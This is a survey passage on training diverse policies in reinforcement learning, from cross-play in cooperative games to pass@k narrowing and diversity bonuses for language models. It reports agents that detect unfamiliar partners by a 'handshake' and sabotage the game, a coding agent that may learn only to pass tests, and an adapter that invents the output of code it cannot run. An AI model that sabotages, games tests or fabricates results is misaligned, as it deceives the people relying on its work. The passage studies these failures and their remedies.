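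A different objective is useful for some purposes, such as training agents to cooperate with people. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, point out that practice partners usually all maximise the game's official reward, whereas people have their own preferences. They therefore train partners to maximise other weighted sums of features, to imitate such preferences.

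Tang and colleagues also trained an agent against policies from altered games to teach it to adapt to its partner. In the ten-round stag hunt, the agent chose the stag 9.3 times on average with a partner who always did so, and 7.3 times with one who copied the agent's previous move. They call the agent successful with every partner tested, but it still chose the stag 3.6 times on average with a partner who always hunted hares, losing 50 points each time. The results for that partner varied widely.

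### Cross-play and incompatible policies

In cooperative games, cross-play can test whether two policies differ without comparing their actions or states. Let $J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ be the average return when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$. If $J(\pi_i, \pi_i)$ and $J(\pi_j, \pi_j)$ are high but $J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ is low, the two policies must rely on different conventions.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, turn this test into a training objective. They prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar. The reason is that replacing a player with a near-copy hardly changes the team's return, so a large drop must come from a real difference in behaviour. Their method, LIPO, trains each policy to do well with its own team and badly with the others. A simple version of the objective is

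$$\max_{\pi_i} \ J(\pi_i, \pi_i) - \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} J(\pi_i, \pi_j),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of cross-play. In their experiments, LIPO found more solutions than methods that vary actions or trajectories. *n-LIPO* extends the approach to larger teams.

Many trivial differences don't make policies incompatible, such as taking different routes to the same kitchen counter without getting in a partner's way. But solutions that most people would group together can be incompatible. In Monster-Hunt, a pair that waits in the top left corner and a pair that waits in the bottom right follow the same strategy. If they swap partners, the players wait in opposite corners and meet the monster alone, so the pairs count as different under cross-play.

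The objective can also favour duplicate policies. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which players must learn to meet at any of four corners, some of which give higher rewards than others. A set of four policies that each go to a different corner has a LIPO score of $36 - 48\alpha$. A set with two copies each of the policies for only two corners scores $40 - 40\alpha$, which is higher for every positive $\alpha$. The same problem affects a related method in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman et al., 2023), although the training partners it produced did improve an agent's play with capable strangers.

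Training all the teams at once can be unstable, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025). CoMeDi, a later method, adds one policy at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed. It is also designed to stop policies from sabotaging the game when they recognise an unfamiliar partner, because sabotage would lower cross-play scores without producing a new solution.

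### Effective diversity in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is no joint return to compare. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, instead measure the variety of ways in which good agents beat each other. Let $A_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s average result against agent $j$, from 1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss. Now imagine a game in which each player picks an agent from the population to play on its behalf. A Nash equilibrium of this game gives each agent a probability $p_i$, and agents that are not worth picking get zero. The effective diversity is

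$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(A_{ij}, 0).$$

For rock, paper and scissors, each probability is 1/3 and there are three winning pairings, so $d = 3 \times 1/9 = 1/3$. A second copy of scissors shares the first one's probability and leaves $d$ unchanged. An agent that loses to all the others adds nothing to $d$, however unusual its play. If the favoured agent in each pairing wins only 60 per cent of the time, $A_{ij}$ falls to 0.2 and $d$ to 0.07.

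This measure therefore excludes differences that never affect a result. But $d$ is also zero when two equally strong agents always draw, even if they play in completely different styles, and when one agent beats all the others. It measures how agents exploit each other, but it cannot count the solutions to a game.

To increase effective diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent that has a positive probability against the agents it already beats or ties with. Training against the agents it loses to would have the opposite effect. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock would become more like scissors to beat paper, and the three agents would grow more alike. They tested the method on two games about dividing limited resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads ten coins over three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. With the same amount of training, the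 method produced stronger populations than self-play or training against the whole population. It can go wrong when every agent has a different weakness, because it may then produce many specialists that each beat only one opponent.

### Diversity as a response to an uncertain reward

In June 2026, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that varied behaviour is the rational response to not knowing the exact reward. A person who asks a language model for a story, for example, may have preferences that the request does not mention. Their method, ROSA, replaces the single reward with a probability distribution $\rho$ over reward functions. The policy gives $n$ answers to the same prompt, and under each reward function only the best answer counts:

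$$J_{\text{ROSA}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\big[\max_i R(y_i)\big]\Big].$$

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, one giving 1 point for answer A and the other giving 1 point for answer B. With $n = 2$, a policy that always answers A scores 1/2. If a policy instead picks A or B at random each time, its two answers include the right one with probability 3/4 under either function, so it scores 3/4, the maximum. The ordinary average reward is 1/2 for both policies, so it does not favor the one that varies its answers.

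The distribution also controls how often the best policy gives each answer. If the function that favours A has a probability of 0.8, the best policy with $n = 2$ answers A 80 per cent of the time. With $n = 5$, it answers A only 59 per cent of the time, because over five attempts it can give the other answer more often and still be likely to give A at least once.

GX-Chen and colleagues have two main objections to diversity bonuses. A bonus for randomness gives every answer some probability, including very bad ones, and other bonuses can rank a worse but more varied policy above a better one. As an example, take a bonus that multiplies the reward for a correct answer by the chance that a second answer differs from it. Both A and B count as correct for this bonus, and C is wrong:

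| Probabilities of A, B and C | Score with the bonus | ROSA score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Moving some probability from A to the wrong answer raises the score with the bonus but lowers the ROSA score. ROSA never rewards a wrong answer just for being different. The second objection still partly applies, since ROSA ranks the policy in the last row, which is wrong a fifth of the time, above the policy in the first row, which is never wrong.

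In one experiment, a small network was trained to produce numbers under two opposing rewards, one for matching the parity of the last number in the prompt and one for the opposite parity. The network learned nothing from ordinary training because the rewards cancelled out, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another experiment, a language model solved mathematics problems with a separate reward for each of four ranges of answer length. After ordinary training, most of its answers were between 400 and 1,600 characters long. After training with ROSA, its answers covered all four ranges and were just as accurate overall.

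ROSA produces a single policy that varies its answers, and the analysis covers tasks with one decision, such as giving a complete answer to a prompt. The proofs assume that each reward function has its own unique best answer. As with reward randomization, someone has to supply the alternative reward functions. In CoinRun, one could include a reward for getting the coin and another for going right, but in the original training levels both would give the same reward to every successful run. ROSA would then not encourage the policy to learn both behaviours unless the designer added levels with the coin somewhere else.

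## Applying these methods to language models and agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished answer. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, then use reinforcement learning to make good answers more likely.

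A robot's policy usually starts from random weights, so training has to find every solution. A language model's pretrained weights already give some probability to many solutions, and training can lose solutions as well as find them. Policies trained from the same model also start as exact copies of it. Each full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, and training it needs several times that. It takes less memory to freeze the shared weights and train a small adapter, a set of added weights, for each policy.

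It is also harder to tell whether two policies differ. Because the state contains all the earlier text, two answers that begin with different words never share a state again, even if the rest is identical. Most differences between texts are only in wording. For example, one can find the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6 by Heron's formula, or by splitting it into two right-angled triangles of height 4. Rewording either solution changes most of its tokens but not the method.

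### How reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

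If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

To see what training does to the range of problems a model can solve, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

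$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first problem in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 0.26 to 0.45, but its average pass@256 has fallen from almost 1 to 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with few attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the original (base) models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found a sound solution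 to 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's closed only part of the gap between them.

Two later results support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

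One explanation is that training rarely samples the solutions that the model loses. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that if a correct answer has a probability of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight sampled answers contain no correct answer. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the shared weights and make the model's output less varied, so the rare answer can disappear before training rewards it. Zhou's remedy applies GRPO only to problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the rest. In three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

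### How general is the effect?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@k can hide real gains. They found that some problems a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Much of this loss came late in training. On two of the harder tests, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

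Their method puts most weight on unsolved problems. A problem with no correct answer in eight attempts gets a weight of 6, one correct answer gives 2.1, three give 0.19, and the algorithm skips problems with four or more. It can learn from complete failures because wrong answers earn −1 without any comparison to the group, which makes those particular answers less likely. The table gives pass@256 in per cent:

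| Test | Base model | Plain policy gradient | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Weighted training also raised pass@1 above the base model's on all four tests, by 2.5 to 12.7 points. The large gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. Zhou's remedy protects unsolved problems from training, while weighted training concentrates on them. Because these opposite approaches both improved pass@256 over ordinary training, the cause of the narrowing is not yet settled.

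Whether a solution counts as new also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so 256 failures don't show that the model can't solve the problem.

Ordinary training does not always lower pass@k, at least for moderate values of $k$. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GRPO training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average pass@128 on four competition tests from 50.2 to 53.4 per cent, with slight falls on two tests and rises on the other two. All these pass@k results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most from far smaller ones, so they do not establish a limit on what larger models can discover with longer training.

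Pass@k is also a poor measure of how many methods a model can use. A model that solves every problem by one method gets a perfect score, and a model that can no longer use Heron's formula keeps the same score if it can still split the triangle. For open-ended requests, Li and colleagues therefore counted answers with different meanings. GRPO reduced the average number per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 2.95 to 2.31 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

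### Rewarding a set of attempts

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score several attempts together. For $n$ attempts from a state $s$, the objective is

$$f(s, \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n R(\tau_i)\Big)\, d(s,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n),$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that are distinct, or 0 if they are all the same. With rewards of 0 or 1, four successes by one route score 0 and four successes by two routes score 0.5. Two successes and two failures, all by different routes, also score 0.5.

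All the attempts in a set receive the same learning signal, which is the set's score minus the average for sets from that state. A failed attempt can therefore become more likely because its set is varied and fairly successful. This preserves strategies that are not yet fully developed. However, GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to diversity bonuses also applies to this method, since a worse but more varied policy can rank above a better one.

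The objective discourages the policy from using only one solution. Suppose two routes always succeed, and the policy takes the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. With sets of four, the expected score is $\tfrac12\big(1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4\big)$, which is 0.44 when $p = 0.5$, 0.17 when $p = 0.9$ and 0 when $p = 1$.

Hamid and colleagues tested this in BabyAI and Minigrid, where an agent moves through rooms and follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The policy was a small network, not a large language model, but it was also pretrained, on expert demonstrations. Two attempts counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. After fine-tuning the policy on 50 layouts, the researchers also started the agent in other rooms. The table gives the success rate in per cent from the usual starting point and, after the slash, from the new ones. REINFORCE is the basic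 policy-gradient method.

| Task | Pretrained | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 / 30.2 | 73.0 / 41.3 | 46.2 / 21.1 | 80.2 / 60.6 |
| Pickup | 21.4 / 15.2 | 39.8 / 22.0 | 33.4 / 12.5 | 63.2 / 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 / 20.0 | 45.4 / 19.3 | 32.2 / 16.6 | 47.0 / 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 / 23.8 | 33.4 / 22.5 | 38.8 / 26.6 | 45.2 / 34.3 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 / 65.0 | 89.6 / 82.7 | 89.2 / 15.3 | 92.4 / 88.7 |

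REINFORCE with a bonus for rarely tried actions did slightly better than polychromic PPO on Synthseq and Four Rooms from the usual starting point. Polychromic PPO had a larger advantage with new starting points and repeated attempts. In BabyAI, REINFORCE and PPO solved fewer layouts than the pretrained policy when all had many attempts, while polychromic PPO matched or beat the pretrained policy for almost every number of attempts $k$.

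The algorithm has to return to earlier states and try again from there. This is easy when a model is writing text, because it can continue the same opening in several ways. An agent cannot always return to an earlier state, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

### Comparing the meaning of answers

Diversity Quality Optimization, or DQO, applies the determinant idea from DvD to text. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a separate network to turn each answer into a vector of length 1, called an embedding. The matrix $L$ holds the dot products between the embeddings of $k$ answers. Answer $i$ then earns a bonus for what it adds to the group,

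$$b_i = \alpha \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)},$$

where $L_{-i}$ leaves that answer out and $\alpha$ is the weight of diversity. Suppose two of three answers have identical embeddings and the third is at right angles to them. With $\alpha = 1$, the third earns $\log 2 = 0.69$ and each duplicate earns $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. Without the identity matrix $I$, the determinant for the group would be 0 and its logarithm minus infinity.

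In a simple test, a model had to recommend a city to visit. When trained with GRPO, it recommended the same city repeatedly. With a bonus for average distance, it recommended mostly two cities, which is the clustering that DvD's determinant was meant to prevent. It recommended the widest range of cities when trained with the determinant.

City names are easy to tell apart, but an embedding of a longer answer mixes what it means with how it is written. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) separates diversity of meaning, sentence structure and style. It also uses determinants to define which sets of texts are likely. In several settings, embeddings from the language model's internal activations worked about as well as those from a small network trained to capture meaning, though they were not consistently better.

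Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if four jokes about programming all have a quality of 0.9 and two of them use the same pun on "bug", those two each differ from only two of the other three jokes and score 0.6, while the remaining two score 0.9. Unlike the polychromic objective, DARLING gives each answer its own score, so a wrong answer with a quality of 0 gets 0 however unusual it is.

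For mathematics, Li and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model label pairs of solutions as equivalent or not, then trained a smaller network on its labels. They also tried a cheaper measure, the share of four-token sequences that appear in no other answer. The table gives average results in per cent on four competition tests for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
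|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Quality times unusual wording | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |

The wording reward encouraged the model to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, which makes an answer's wording unusual without adding a new method. With a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and by 10.2 points with 128 attempts (pass@128), which suggests that it preserved useful differences.

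On open-ended requests, DARLING raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average number of distinct answers to 5.49, compared with 3.59 for the wording reward. Part of this gain depended on dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When the division was kept, training with DARLING's classifier gave an average of 3.35.

The classifier may count two answers as different when the user would not. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and no explanation, the 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon four times before DARLING training. After training, it named three different shops in four answers, but gave several sentences of reasons each time. Two of those answers named the same shop for different reasons, and Li and colleagues count them as meaningfully distinct.

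### Agents with several strategies

When an agent acts over many steps, the record of its actions is easier to compare than prose. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TJPO, which trains one model to spread its attempts across features that the user chooses, such as the types of action or the places visited. Adding the same diversity bonus to every attempt in a group would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. TJPO therefore credits each attempt for its own contribution to diversity, based either on its average distance from the others or on how much it increases a determinant.

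The main test used a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. The researchers measured diversity only among successful attempts:

| Training | Success | Diversity of actions | Diversity of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a diversity term | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| TJPO with action types | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
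| TJPO with places | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

These versions use average distance. When the action version used the determinant instead, it kept the original success rate of 91.6 per cent and more than doubled the determinant-based score for actions. Penalising repeated tokens while the original model wrote its answers did not make its behaviour more varied. The average-distance scores barely changed, and one of the two penalties lowered the determinant-based scores by about 40 per cent.

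Fu, Cao and colleagues also selected tasks with known alternative solutions and tested the models on them without further training. When the user restricted where the agent could go, TJPO succeeded within the rules 8.3 percentage points more often than the original method. When something in the house had changed, it succeeded 7.5 points more often. Having several strategies was useful in these tests, but the user had already chosen which differences should matter.

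### Training a population of adapters

Hedayatian and colleagues used RePPO to train populations of language models based on Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B. Each population had five members, each a separate adapter on a shared frozen model. An adapter had 35 million weights for Qwen and 62 million for Granite, about 2 per cent of the model's size. In each of 100 rounds, every member wrote eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.

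The behaviour descriptor measured code, checks, notation and formatting. Wrong answers counted as neutral on all four features, so a member could not count as different by writing them in an unusual style. The table compares the populations on 1,447 test problems. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that guesses which member wrote a solution, where chance is 20 per cent.

| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@40 | Vendi Score | Author identified |
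|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 32.0% | 69.4% | – | – |
| Qwen, five independent runs | 42.3% | 71.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen, RePPO | 41.3% | 71.5% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, none | 23.3% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Granite, five independent runs | 56.0% | 79.3% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 79.1% | 2.57 | 81% |

For the trained populations, pass@40 combines eight attempts from each of the five members. RePPO's members wrote in clearly different styles, but together they solved almost exactly as many problems as the independently trained members. If they had learned different methods, the group would probably have solved more.

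Their solutions confirm that most of the variety was in presentation. One problem asked how many ways six girls and two boys can sit in a row if the boys sit together. All five Qwen members treated the boys as one unit and calculated $7! \times 2! = 10{,}080$. They could instead have chosen one of the seven pairs of neighbouring seats and then arranged the children. One member included Python in 92 per cent of its solutions, almost always after solving the problem in prose. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which matched the code's real output only half the time.

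Asking the untrained model to write in five different styles worked worse than training. It produced Vendi Scores of at most 1.11 and lowered accuracy.

### Varied answers and separately trained models

Except for RePPO, the methods above produce one model that varies its behaviour. This variety helps when a user wants several ideas or an agent needs another way to finish a task, but it is little evidence of what goal the model has learned. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It may sometimes write a loop and sometimes a recursive function, but that does not show whether it has learned to write correct programs or only programs that pass the tests.

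Separately trained models are more relevant to this question because they have different weights. One might learn the first goal and another the second, even if they earn the same reward in training. Their behaviour would then differ when the tests missed an error. Adapters on a shared model are a weak version of this experiment because they inherit the same pretrained tendencies and change only a small part of the model. Hedayatian and colleagues tested their adapters on more mathematics problems with the same measure of success, which could not reveal a difference in goals.

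Samples from one model can still be informative if the two goals would lead to different actions in the situation being sampled. Tests for reward-seeking try to create such situations. If the coding agent sometimes exploits a missing test and sometimes fixes the error anyway, neither goal alone describes its behaviour.

### Curvature and sequential search on large models

Hedayatian and colleagues call their experiment the first use of quality-diversity reinforcement learning to fine-tune large language models. Ridge Rider, RSPO and SIPO were tested on much smaller networks. Adapters remove only some of the obstacles to using these methods on language models.

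Ridge Rider uses the Hessian, which would have about 1.2 quadrillion entries even for an adapter with 35 million weights. The approximate version avoids storing this matrix, but would have to estimate curvature from sampled answers that each earn a single 0 or 1. A pretrained model is also a difficult starting point because it already prefers some answers to others, whereas Ridge Rider begins where the policy does not favour any of several equivalent options.

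Sequential training would be easier to set up, since one could train an adapter, freeze it and start the next from the same model. The hard part is deciding which answers count as new. RSPO accepts a trajectory if its actions are unlikely enough under the earlier policies. If an earlier model writes "therefore" 99 per cent of the time and "so" 1 per cent of the time, each switch to "so" adds about 4.6 to the new answer's negative log-likelihood under that model. With enough of these switches, an answer could pass any fixed threshold while using the same method. A classifier like DARLING's could replace the likelihood test, but the new model might then learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

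## When measured diversity is trivial

An algorithm that maximises a diversity measure can produce degenerate diversity, a high score that comes from differences that do not matter to how the task is solved. This happens when such differences are an easier way to raise the score than finding a new solution.

### Actions that make no difference

In simulated football, a player far from the ball can do almost anything without affecting the attack. Fu and colleagues point out that a policy can therefore raise an action-based diversity score just by making an idle player act randomly.

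Suppose an earlier policy makes the idle player stand still 91 per cent of the time and gives each of 18 other actions a probability of 0.5 per cent. A new policy that keeps this behaviour has a cross-entropy of 0.56 per step, while one that picks the idle player's action at random has a cross-entropy of 5.0. Over 100 steps the difference comes to about 450, even if the other ten players do what they did before. The task reward is the same whatever the idle player does, so it does not discourage the random actions.

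To see how this affects training, Fu and colleagues replaced the state distance in their algorithm, SIPO, with cross-entropy. The average number of passing routes among four policies fell from 3.0 to 2.7 in the smallest drill, to 2.3 in the counter-attack and to 1.7 at the corner kick. They attribute the drop to duplicate actions in the game, different commands that have the same effect. With only three seeds, the drop is clear only at the corner kick.

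A simple test is to make the idle player stand still in every policy. If the team still scores by the same route, that player's actions were not part of the solution.

Measuring states instead of actions helps, but states can also differ in unimportant ways. In the football counter-attack task, four SIPO policies with four different passing patterns had a state entropy of 0.0378. Four ordinary runs that kept passing to the same player had a higher entropy, 0.0397. Shooting from different positions spreads the states widely, while an extra pass between neighbouring players hardly changes them. Fu and colleagues therefore stopped relying on entropy for football and instead counted passing routes, which they inferred from the player nearest the ball at each moment.

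### Scores that are already at the maximum

A bounded score can be so close to its maximum that it no longer separates good methods from bad ones. Zhou and colleagues used DvD's determinant, which cannot exceed 1, to compare sets of five policies on four simulated robots:

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 0.033 | 0.418 | 0.188 | 0.965 |
| Masood and Doshi-Velez | 0.051 | 0.468 | 0.179 | 0.996 |
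| Population with a cross-entropy bonus | 0.160 | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.999 |
| DvD | 0.275 | 0.656 | 0.542 | 1.000 |
| SMERL | 0.003 | 0.674 | 0.669 | – |
| RSPO | 0.359 | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.999 |

On Half-Cheetah the differences are large enough to mean something. On Humanoid, plain restarts already score 0.965, which leaves almost no room for any method to do better. (SMERL has no score there because its returns were too low.)

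This happens because the kernel's similarity falls very quickly with distance. If all five policies are equally far apart, a determinant of 0.965 corresponds to a similarity of 0.063 between each pair, or a distance of about 2.4 kernel widths. Doubling that distance lowers the similarity to 0.00002 and raises the determinant to 1.000. The determinant therefore stays between 0.965 and 1 whether the gaits differ slightly or completely. At that point, moving the policies further apart hardly changes the score, so it also stops guiding training.

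The same thing happened on StarCraft's colossus map. Four ordinary runs that looked identical to a viewer scored 0.981. Three other methods, which found two, three and four distinct strategies, all scored 1.000.

A wider kernel can make the differences visible again. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the kernel's denominator by ten when they tested novelty thresholds on Humanoid. With the original kernel, all the scores would have been above 0.999 and almost identical. But a wider kernel still compares actions, so an irrelevant movement counts as much as a new gait.

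### Abandoning good behaviour for novelty

If novelty depends on what the other agents are doing, a good policy can lose its value when another agent copies it. Suppose two agents both take the left corridor, and each updates its policy against the other's last position. Both switch to the right corridor, where they are the same again, so both switch back. Neither stays long enough to learn either route well. Parker-Holder and colleagues call this cycling and attribute it to methods in which each agent considers only its own contribution to diversity.

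One reported example comes from tests on four tasks, each with one main solution, where the novelty-search method often did well at first and then abandoned successful behaviour. But the plots are of returns, which can show that the agents left a good policy but not that they went back to an old one. A novelty bonus that is too large would produce the same curve.

Exact cycling is impossible if agents take turns, every update improves the agent's own objective, and the measure of distance between policies stays fixed. Each update then raises the sum of all returns and weighted distances, so the agents cannot return to an earlier set of policies. In practice, updates are noisy and the method redraws the states on which it compares policies, so cycles can still occur.

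In either case, the warning sign is a best return that rises and then falls, so a copy saved halfway through training beats the final policy. DvD still did well with a constant diversity weight, so it seems to avoid the problem mainly by updating all the agents together. Sequential methods avoid cycling by freezing their reference policies.

### Giving up reward to be different

A diversity term can also make a policy worse at its task. In the objective behind RePPO, the weight on policy $k$'s own return is

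$$W_k = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne k}\sqrt{\frac{f_i}{f_k}}\; e^{-\|b_k - b_i\|^2/\ell^2},$$

where $f$ is a policy's quality and $b$ its behaviour descriptor. For four identical policies the weight is $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$, so each policy can improve the objective by earning less. If each has a quality of 1, the whole population scores $4 - 6 = -2$, and if all four become half as good it scores −1. The repulsion between exact copies is zero, so at first getting worse is the only change the gradient favours. A weak policy is affected even more easily. One neighbour with the same behaviour and more than four times the quality is enough to make its weight negative.

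Hedayatian and colleagues tested the exact weight on Humanoid, and training collapsed in all three seeds. The best policies averaged a return of 282, compared with 8,336 for standard RePPO, which fixes the weight at 1. Policies tend to behave alike early in training, which makes the weights negative. The policies then learn behaviors such as falling over immediately, and PPO did not recover from this.

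Other methods keep the reward signal intact but fill their sets with policies that barely perform the task. When no minimum return was required, the archives of DCRL-ME and PPGA looked far more diverse on the four-legged Ant than RePPO's population. Hedayatian and colleagues inspected the archives and found many robots standing nearly still with different combinations of legs in the air. Four legs allow 16 such combinations, and an Ant earns a bonus just for surviving. Only about 61 of DCRL-ME's 1,024 policies reached a quarter of the best known return. Recalculating a diversity score at several minimum returns can expose this problem. If the score falls sharply as the minimum rises, most of the variety came from policies that do not solve the task.

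Diversity can also be harmful when policies learn from each other's data. Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, studied training on 24,576 simulated environments at once, with one leader policy and five followers. The leader also learns from the followers' experience, giving each sample a weight $w$ equal to the leader's probability of the action divided by the follower's. The number of samples that effectively count is

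$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four samples count as four if their weights are equal, but as only 1.2 if one has a weight of 3.7 and the others 0.1 each. With SAPG, an existing method that does not limit how far followers drift from the leader, the effective share of samples in a robot-hand task was 2 per cent. Shitanda and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence between followers and leader, which raised the share to 76–94 per cent, depending on the penalty's strength.

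Their full method also includes a small reward that stops the followers from bunching together. It scored 35.3 in a task where two robot arms reorient an object, compared with 5.1 for SAPG. The two methods did not differ significantly in two of the six hand and arm tasks. In the simpler walking tasks, a method that trains more loosely connected policies learned faster than both. The penalty alone also beat SAPG in the two tasks where they tested it separately, so limiting diversity seems to help. But their aim was to train one strong leader, and policies that train only on their own experience do not have this problem.

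### Sabotage in cooperative games

Methods such as LIPO look for teams whose members play well with each other and badly with members of other teams. An agent can meet both aims by detecting an unfamiliar partner and then playing badly on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* calls the recognition signal a handshake. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, a player might put a plate in an odd place, where a teammate from the same training run would pick it up. If the partner keeps fetching onions instead, the first player sabotages the game.

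Some invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose the first team earns 10, and the objective subtracts half the cross-play return from a new team's own return:

| New team | Own return | Cross-play return | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first team | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Uses a different strategy | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Copies the first team, with a handshake and sabotage | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

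The saboteurs win although they have learned nothing new about cooking.

The problem also occurs in Hanabi, where agents learned to play useless cards to end games with unfamiliar partners quickly. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, argue that reasonable policies should not sabotage the game, should not depend on arbitrary labels such as the names of the colours, and should lose only some of their score with unfamiliar partners. They found that existing methods did not produce teams that were all three of diverse, strong and reasonable. Their remedy relies on Hanabi players being unable to see their own cards. During training, the algorithm generates a hidden history that fits what the agent has observed but could have come from play with its own team, so the agent cannot tell from its observations which kind of partner it has.

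When everything in a game is visible, there is no hidden history to invent, and CoMeDi uses mixed-play instead. It starts an episode with a random mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing, then switches without notice to the agent's own team and rewards good play from there. The agent can no longer infer from a failed handshake that it will be rewarded for failing, so sabotage can reduce its reward. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) separates the two aims. The agents only try to earn reward, while extra partners, which the researchers discard after training, steer them towards the adversarial objective.

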